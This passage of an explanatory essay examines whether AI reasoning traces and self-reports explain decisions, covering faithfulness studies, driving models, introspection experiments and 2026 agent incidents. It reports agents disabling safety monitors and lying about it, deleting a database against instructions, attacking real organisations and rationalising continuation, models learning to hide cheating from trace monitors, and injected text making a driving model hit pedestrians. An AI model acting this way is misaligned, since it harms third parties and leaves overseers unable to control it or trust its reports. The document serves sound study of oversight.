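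In 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR and, separately, Emmons and colleagues defended traces as a source of information. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises their position as the view that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. Hint experiments don't create that need, because a model can read "the answer is C" and output C without writing any reasoning. It can therefore leave the hint out of its trace without making the task harder. Planning a long series of actions would be much harder without writing down the intermediate steps, and if the model wrote them down, someone reading the trace could see the plan.

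The two sides disagree less than the title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, and METR's argument doesn't require traces to be complete. They differ mainly in what they want a trace to do. Someone monitoring an agent for signs of sabotage needs the trace to reveal the plan, and a few omitted influences matter little. The customers whose street flooded want to know which influence was decisive, and the trace could omit it.

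The experiments on difficulty mostly support METR and Emmons and colleagues, since models relied more on their written reasoning when they found the task hard. But how hard a task is depends on the model. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without writing out the steps, so a newer model may not need a trace for a task that once required one.

A long agent task contains both kinds of situation. Suppose the pumping-station agent spends 39 steps comparing flow readings, working out which valves to close and keeping track of which ones it has closed. It could hardly do this without writing anything down, so its traces are probably a good guide to how it did the work. At step 40, the one the customers are asking about, it has to choose between silencing the alarm and leaving it on. That choice is more like a multiple-choice question with a hint in the prompt. The agent could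 make it without any written reasoning, and the trace may omit what led the agent to its choice.

The text also matters in an agent task because later steps build on it. If the agent writes "sensor 4 is faulty" at step 13, it may treat this as established at step 40. Jia and Mu suggest that their inserted errors resemble a wrong result from a tool or a mistaken report from another agent. They see a dilemma for anyone monitoring traces, because the trace reveals little on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the model follows an error before anyone can step in. Later investigators are better placed, since the transcript shows the effects of an error that the agent followed. But Jia and Mu tested single questions, so their results don't show how often an error would persist through 27 more steps, each of which gives the agent another chance to notice it.

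### Training models to write faithful traces

If traces leave out influences, developers could train models to include them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this by rewarding traces that help a reader predict what the model would have done in a different situation. Their method works like this when the influence is a hint:

1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
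2. Show a second model, the simulator, the first model's trace and answer from the run with the hint. Ask it to predict the answer from the run without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, count the trace as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, have the first model rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards the faithful traces and away from the unfaithful ones.

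The training rewards the model for disclosing that it followed a hint, without discouraging it from following hints. The disclosure must be detailed enough for a reader to work out what would have happened without the hint, which is very close to the but-for question an investigator wants to answer.

A model could cheat by claiming in every trace that the hint had influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore score the result with a measure that combines two rates:

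score = √(share of influenced answers the simulator detects × share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears)

If every trace contained a claim of influence and the simulator therefore labeled every answer as influenced, it would correctly identify 100% of the influenced answers and 0% of the others, for a score of 0. If it correctly identified 90% of the influenced answers and 80% of the others, the score would be √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 85%.

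Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B, far more than telling the model how the test worked did. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

The 35-point improvement applied only narrowly. When Hase and Potts trained models on more varied changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on hints in favour of an answer also didn't carry over to hints against one. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than influences in general. What they learned might well not cover a maintenance note that makes an alarm seem less credible.

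*Drop the Act* (2026) addresses the other problem, text that has no effect on the answer. It uses probes to find steps that a model writes after settling on its answer, so that training can filter them out. On held-out examples, the probes distinguished these steps from the rest well in all four areas tested, including maths, programming and tool use. Removing them should make a trace easier to check, but it won't by itself make the model mention the hint in the steps that remain.

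Many researchers are wary of training on traces. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had one model read another's traces for signs that it was cheating on its tasks. According to Šekrst, training the model too hard against this monitor taught it to write traces that hid its intentions while it went on cheating. If a developer penalises the sentence "I'll edit the test so that it passes", the model can avoid the penalty by not editing the test or by not writing the sentence, and the training doesn't necessarily favour the honest option.

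Korbak and colleagues, also in 2025, described several less obvious ways to lose useful traces. A developer might reward short or tidy reasoning and so change the trace without intending to hide anything. Rewarding only the final answer can also affect the trace, because the same parameters produce both. Training a model to give polite and reassuring answers, for example, may make its traces more polite and reassuring too. And rewarding only correct answers does not specifically favour readable reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that training that rewards only correct answers improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their traces.

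Hase and Potts avoid the most obvious version of the problem because their method rewards disclosure and checks it against what the model did. If a trace denies an influence, the simulator will make wrong predictions, which counts against the model. But the check works only for influences that the researchers thought to vary. If the developer also penalised the model for following hints, disclosing that it had followed one could count against it again.

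### Reasoning traces in driving models

Some newer driving systems are vision-language-action models. They take in camera images, write reasoning such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then produce a path for the car. If the van that braked for a shadow had used such a model, the injured driver might have received an explanation straight from its log. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether such explanations can be trusted.

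*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's autonomous vehicle lab, compared what models wrote with what they did in a simulator. One model, ORION, wrote text that agreed with its actions between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. ORION planned to travel a shorter distance at 81.9% of the steps.

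ORION's driving depended on the text in some arbitrary way that had little to do with the text's meaning. When the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, the effect was almost the same, at 81.4% of steps. Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, had an even larger effect. The text and the actions usually agreed because both were responses to the same images.

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 was almost the reverse. Its text often disagreed with its actions, partly because the model kept generating instructions to slow down after the car had nearly stopped. Yet the meaning of the text had a strong effect on the driving. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds.

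They also inserted "road is clear, accelerate" when the road wasn't clear. Alpamayo then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time. It still always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, apparently because the car was too conspicuous for the text to override. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because text that controls the car can serve as an explanation, but a mistake in that text can also kill someone.

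Alpamayo had learned from real roads, and the simulator's images may have weakened its vision and made it lean more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested it on recordings of real driving and did find a more modest effect. They measured how far an edit to the text moved the planned path, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase:

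effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved the path at most 19% as much as blacking out the cameras did. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with dots generally moved the path more than changing its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars went in the direction stated in the text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly less than half. This test may be a little unfair to Alpamayo, because the result depends only on which side the path ends on. A car that moves right to pass a truck and then returns to its lane could fail even if the text described that maneuver correctly.

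Taken together, the two studies show how little agreement between text and action reveals about whether one causes the other:

| Model | Does the text match what the car does? | Does changing the meaning of the text change the path? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually | Hardly |
| AutoVLA | Usually, for left and right | Slightly |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not | Yes, but much less than blacking out the cameras |

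ORION's text is not a faithful explanation of its driving, though a company might conclude that it is after reviewing the logs and finding that the two nearly always matched.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that a model's reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never treated the missing object as present, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new text. Suppose the van's log had listed the man on the verge as the reason for braking. If the engineers removed him from the images and the text stopped mentioning him, they would have learned only that the text depends on the images. They would still need to check whether the van braked without him there.

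A model's general knowledge of causes isn't much reassurance either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car, which could start to affect it, and which were irrelevant. The best model got 70.6% of the questions right, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, scores on these questions were uncorrelated with accuracy in planning a path when something in the scene changed, so a model that correctly answers that a parked car is irrelevant may still swerve for it.

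Developers have begun to train driving models to produce better reasoning traces. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the planned path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the stated decision. Using the critic's scores as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method for aligning text with actions, and by 18% over training on path accuracy alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as well to rare situations created by editing images.

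Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful trace must pass all of the critic's checks, but that a trace can pass them all without influencing the driving. ORION, whose text and actions usually agree, illustrates this risk. Ruling it out requires changing the text and seeing whether the car drives differently.

Driving models may soon produce less text for investigators to change. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in these models, notes that writing long passages is too slow for real-time driving, and that some developers are moving the reasoning into the network's internal states. After a crash, investigators would then have to examine the network's activations.

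## Asking the system to explain itself afterwards

A self-report is what a system says about its own earlier decision when someone asks. For example, the morning after a water main bursts, the night manager asks the pumping-station agent why it silenced an alarm. The agent replies that a maintenance note had reported false readings from that alarm's sensor.

The self-report came hours after the decision, so unlike the agent's reasoning trace, it could not have influenced that decision. To produce it, a program sent the model the stored transcript with the manager's question at the end, and the model wrote a new answer.

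The evidence a model has about its earlier reasons depends on how much of the transcript it receives. If the same model receives the complete record, it recalculates nearly the same activations for the old tokens and can use them in its new answer. But many products delete old reasoning traces to save space, or replace the early part of a long transcript with a summary. The model then has to infer its reasons from its recorded actions, much as an outside observer would. If the company has switched to a newer model overnight, the manager is questioning a model that didn't make the decision.

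The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's backwards cosine calculation also found a simple case of a false self-report. The model correctly added 36 and 59. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens, as schools teach. But the attribution graph showed one path estimating the size of the total and another working out its last digit. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, who use the school method.

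### How people explain their own choices

People also give false explanations in good faith. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they chose based on qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

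In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued from this and other experiments that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and instead explain them using common theories about what usually causes such judgments. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who had only heard a situation described often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

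Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the theory was hard to disprove, and that one person can't be expected to notice an effect that appears only when researchers compare many people. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers may even have been right. If they looked from left to right and kept preferring the latest pair unless it seemed worse, their choice depended on the order in which they saw the pairs rather than on position itself. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) defended a narrower kind of testimony, arguing that people can accurately report what they are attending to, especially while they are still working on the task.

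Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing details, such as earrings, that were only in the rejected photograph. The researchers called this choice blindness and later found it in shoppers tasting jam and tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

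Some participants may have been sincerely explaining what they liked about the face in front of them. How the experimenter asks also matters a great deal. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, an interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80% of the swaps.

Vivid examples come from a few people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two halves to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right, which the speaking left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene on the left, which it couldn't. When asked to pick matching pictures, P.S. pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken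 shed.

This evidence comes mostly from individual patients with unusual brains, so it can't show how often healthy people invent reasons. The two halves of these patients' brains may also be less separate than the story suggests. Yaïr Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could say when and where something appeared on either side of their field of vision, although they couldn't compare the two sides.

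People partly reconstruct events when they recount them, which is one reason accident investigators compare pilots' accounts with flight recorder data. Some philosophers conclude that demanding faithful explanations from AI would hold it to a higher standard than we hold people.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because an outsider might have given the same answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for such knowledge by training two models on the same facts about one of them. Meta's Llama 70B learned to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to a prompt would be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, learned to answer the same questions about Llama. On new prompts, Llama was right about itself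 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o was right about itself more often than Llama was right about GPT-4o.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to what an investigator would ask. Binder and colleagues had both models predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of their longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, which is far shorter than an agent's transcript.

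Even the successes could be explained by similarity. Similar models tend to predict each other well, and Llama is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for similarity and found no remaining advantage in models' reports about themselves.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test. They measured how often nine models did things such as lying or abandoning a correct answer under pressure, testing three of the models both with and without written reasoning. They then asked for predictions of how these rates would vary between situations. In the results below, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be useless.

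| Prediction | Information provided | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about itself | Its past behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Outside model about it | The same past behaviour | 0.28 |
| Model about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |

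The models' estimates improved with more information, but a model had no advantage in estimating its own behaviour. The models seemed to be applying a general theory of how AI assistants behave, rather like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Given only a description, they also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. If the pumping-station agent writes that it would never knowingly silence a real alarm, the manager mostly learns how AI assistants are supposed to behave.

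Models can sometimes learn specific facts about their own choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to choose on behalf of characters with randomly generated preferences. Its training included no self-reports, yet its descriptions of the preferences became fairly accurate, scoring 0.83 for faithfulness. The model couldn't have guessed the preferences from common sense, because they were random. But a preference reinforced many times in training is probably easier to report than the cause of one decision at step 40.

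### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can test whether a model's self-report reflects anything inside it by changing the model's activations and seeing whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

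An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought and identified the concept before the word appeared in its output, since it could otherwise have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Without an injection, it raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Some failures were odd, such as when the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm.

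Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an investigator's interview. Lindsey gave the model a sentence unrelated to bread, inserted the single word "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, the model often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. This is good evidence that the model's answer drew on its earlier activations and not just on the text. The result also resembles choice blindness, since the model defended a choice it had never made.

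Later studies found similar abilities in open-weight models and started to explain them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Google's Gemma 3 to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress the features that produce a default "no". Before its training as an assistant, the model reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the finished model, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore keep it from reporting some of what it otherwise could.

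Models can notice a change to their activations more easily than they can identify it. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often detected that a concept had been injected into their activations but named the wrong one, commonly apples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook the prompt's influence for a change to their activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They may have detected something unusual without recognising its cause.

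In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The fully trained base model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting. But early in training, when the model's answers were still at chance, a simple probe could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time. The probe also beat chance in a network with random parameters. The disturbance is evidently easy to detect, so a model that can report it may still be unable to report how it reached an answer.

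Leading material can also make a model's reports about itself less accurate. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model distinguished injections from ordinary trials with 75.2% accuracy. After it read a document promoting the idea that models can introspect, its false-alarm rate rose to 97% and its accuracy fell to 37.9%. An interviewer who assures an agent that it understands its own motives might similarly get a more confident but less accurate answer.

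### Training models to describe themselves accurately

Developers normally train a model's answers one at a time, so it can learn to give a good description of its behaviour without learning to make that description true. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes also training models for self-consistency, meaning that what a model says about its behaviour should match what it does. Hase and Potts's training method applies a similar idea to reasoning traces.

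Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried this on a small Llama model:

1. Ask the model how it handles some type of request, such as requests that involve discrimination.
2. Separately, give it a real request of that type, without showing it the description.
3. Have a judge score how well the description and the response agree.
4. Reward the model for agreement, by adjusting its descriptions, its behaviour or both.

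The first test used imaginary coins with different chances of landing heads. The model had learned to produce realistic flips for each coin but was bad at stating the chances. After consistency training, the fit (R²) between its stated chances and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, on ten coins that the training didn't use.

In the second test, an outside model read Llama's description of its rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the description was accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training adjusted its descriptions. Training that adjusted its behaviour instead cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful responses from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

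The method can reward empty descriptions. Early versions of the model often gave "be safe" as the principle they followed, which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers had to require specific descriptions and include requests on both sides of each rule. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, which are often what an accident investigator has to explain.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues trained the model to describe general rules, so a description could be accurate and still leave out why the agent silenced a particular alarm. Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained on records of their own behaviour partly described how they had behaved before the training. A company has the same problem if it retrains its agent after an accident and then asks it what happened.

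### False accounts from agents in use

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor during a coding job and then told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the user as a human programmer. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The false statement alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive the user or had lost track of what it had done.

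In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building, despite instructions to change nothing. By Lemkin's account, the agent admitted the deletion when asked and said it had panicked. It also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he then restored it with Replit's tools.

People could check the claims about the monitor and the database against records, but no record could confirm that the Replit agent had panicked. The agent may have said so simply because that is what a person would write after deleting a database.

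### Using a self-report in an inquiry

The best working rule is to treat an agent's explanation of its own decision as a lead to check, because it may be based on the transcript rather than on memory of the decision. The agent can search thousands of lines of transcript in seconds and may point to one that investigators missed. It may also draw on activations from the time of the decision, though nobody can yet tell from the answer whether it did. Anthropic has asked Claude Mythos 5 follow-up questions, and the same rule applies to its answers.

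At the water company, investigators should first save the transcript and then question copies of the agent running on the same version of the model. "Which parts of the record led to the alarm being silenced?" is a better question than "Did you trust the maintenance note?", because it doesn't suggest an answer. Investigators shouldn't mention the burst main until later, since an agent that knows the outcome may produce an excuse for it. Asking 20 copies will show whether the answer is stable, but not whether it is correct, since they can all repeat the same plausible mistake.

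Presenting the transcript as another agent's work also helps. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it saw as its own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model.

Investigators should then check every claim about actions against the logs, and give the same transcript to an unrelated model. If both models cite the maintenance note as the cause, the self-report has added little to what any reader could infer. If only the agent mentions the manager's instruction to ignore nuisance alarms, investigators can remove that instruction and rerun the decision. If the agent now silences the alarm in 30% of runs instead of 80%, the self-report has helped them find a cause, but the evidence for it comes from the reruns. If the rate doesn't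 change, they should also remove the note and the instruction together, in case either alone was enough to make the agent silence the alarm.

Some of the agent's claims, such as "I panicked", will still be impossible to test. The investigators can record them as the agent's answers, but shouldn't list them as causes.

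## How the 2026 AI agent incidents were explained

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Investigators had the agents' transcripts, including reasoning traces, and could read what the agents had written before almost every action. They still found it hard to work out why the agents had attacked, and Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks.

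### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most add-on software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

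Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models. The evidence was largely what the models had been told and what they had written. In its trace, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and the prompt had given it some reason to think so, so on this account it made an honest mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that a newer, unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real.

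A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* no longer treated the incidents as purely operational. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. Its researchers reached this view by reading the transcripts more closely and running experiments on them.

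### Testing the simulation story

In its trace, Mythos 5 treated 72% of the results of its actions as part of the simulation, and for another 27% it did not address whether they were simulated. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the trace clearly showed the model recognising a sign of the real internet. In one of them, the model noticed that PyPI's protection against bots seemed real. In its next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

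A sincere but stubborn reasoner could have written all of this. To test how ambiguous the evidence was, Anthropic showed each result to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but something about the context of the original run kept it from doing so.

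This comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the copies hadn't seen the prompt. A model that has been told it has no internet access should require more evidence before concluding otherwise, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each result is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent results would shift the odds by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, making the real internet more likely. The actual results weren't independent, since one very good simulation would explain many of them at once, but Mythos 5 saw far more than seven.

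The reruns tested the July explanation more directly. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it stop. Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. At an earlier point, while still exploring, it took actions outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, whether the evidence suggested that the internet was real or simulated.

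The model's view of its surroundings may still have mattered, because a model can write that a target might be real while thinking it probably isn't. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The results fit a model that stops when it is certain it would do harm but not when it only suspects it would. That is reckless in the ordinary sense, like demolishing a building you think might be occupied without looking inside. Mythos 5 never systematically checked whether the internet was real.

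The model's earlier actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never without a reminder. A rerun that begins late in a transcript includes those earlier actions, so it may overstate how often a model would behave the same way from a fresh start.

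### What Claude answered when asked

Anthropic's researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

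Late in the run, the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary, and the rate jumped to about 40%. The jump is hard to interpret because the rate had fallen after an earlier summary. It therefore doesn't clearly show that the model's earlier text had been sustaining its denials.

The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding at those odds, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Nothing about the target had changed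 between the two answers, so at least one of them wasn't an honest report of what the model believed.

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations, but described the results as weak. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions, and these descriptions suggested that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions whose traces called it simulated.

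The autoencoders also consistently described 103 of the model's answers as rationalisations, out of 2,430 in which it had called its actions harmless. As Anthropic points out, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The autoencoders also produce false details. The case against the July explanation would be about as strong without evidence from them.

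Anthropic writes that in practice it trusts traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because relying on the trace misled it in July. Its reruns are better evidence of what influenced the model, although language models graded most of the results and people couldn't check all of the grades. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single percentage but should affect both sides of a comparison similarly, so the gap between 11% and 88% is more reliable than either figure alone.

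The model's explanation that the environment was simulated also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic ran the transcript through this monitor, which is built on another Claude model and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the trace led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the trace removed, it flagged about 50%.

### Why two other Claude models attacked

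Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company for a different reason. The fictional target in its exercise had almost the same name as an existing business. The model recognized that the business was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it could reach the website. When Anthropic asked, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

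If that was the real explanation, extra proof that the company existed shouldn't have made any difference, but evidence about permission should have. Anthropic edited the transcript to check, and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's systems:

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
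| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this case, the trace pointed to the right explanation, and the reruns confirmed it, but that explanation did little to justify what the model did. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

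The research model's case shows the danger of reading too much into a single run. After its practice target shut down, the model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into an outside company's systems. Eventually it recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic had presented this in July as a hopeful sign.

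When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The real company's name had some effect, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. But the good ending was mostly luck, though the model might well have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, as Anthropic thinks they may have been, it could have gone on much longer.

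The research model was more candid than Mythos 5, but its answers still didn't reliably predict its behaviour. It always admitted at least some bias when asked about its reading of the evidence. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it then continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

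One edit helped explain why the model had started looking for other targets. The researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, it then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Having an impossible task and no way out was apparently one cause of the attack, and the simulation explanation doesn't include it.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic has analysed this case in much less depth.

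### Looking for a cause in training

The reruns show what influenced Mythos 5 during the incident, but not why training produced a model that reasoned this way. To find out, Anthropic searched its training records for similar reasoning. For five models, roughly 2% to 4% of episodes contained mild forms of it, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. These rates didn't rise during training. They probably would have if training had been rewarding this reasoning.

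The pattern closest to the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved mock websites, which the model correctly recognised as fake, and tasks whose intended solution didn't work. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training is simulated. This is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't shown that this habit caused the PyPI incident, and it reports no single root cause.

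Anthropic found a decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that something couldn't be done. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a halfway point with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

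The experiment shows that different training could have reduced the problem, but not where the problem came from, since the model at the halfway point already scored 6. Similarly, Tesla's software updates largely ended the unexplained braking without revealing its cause.

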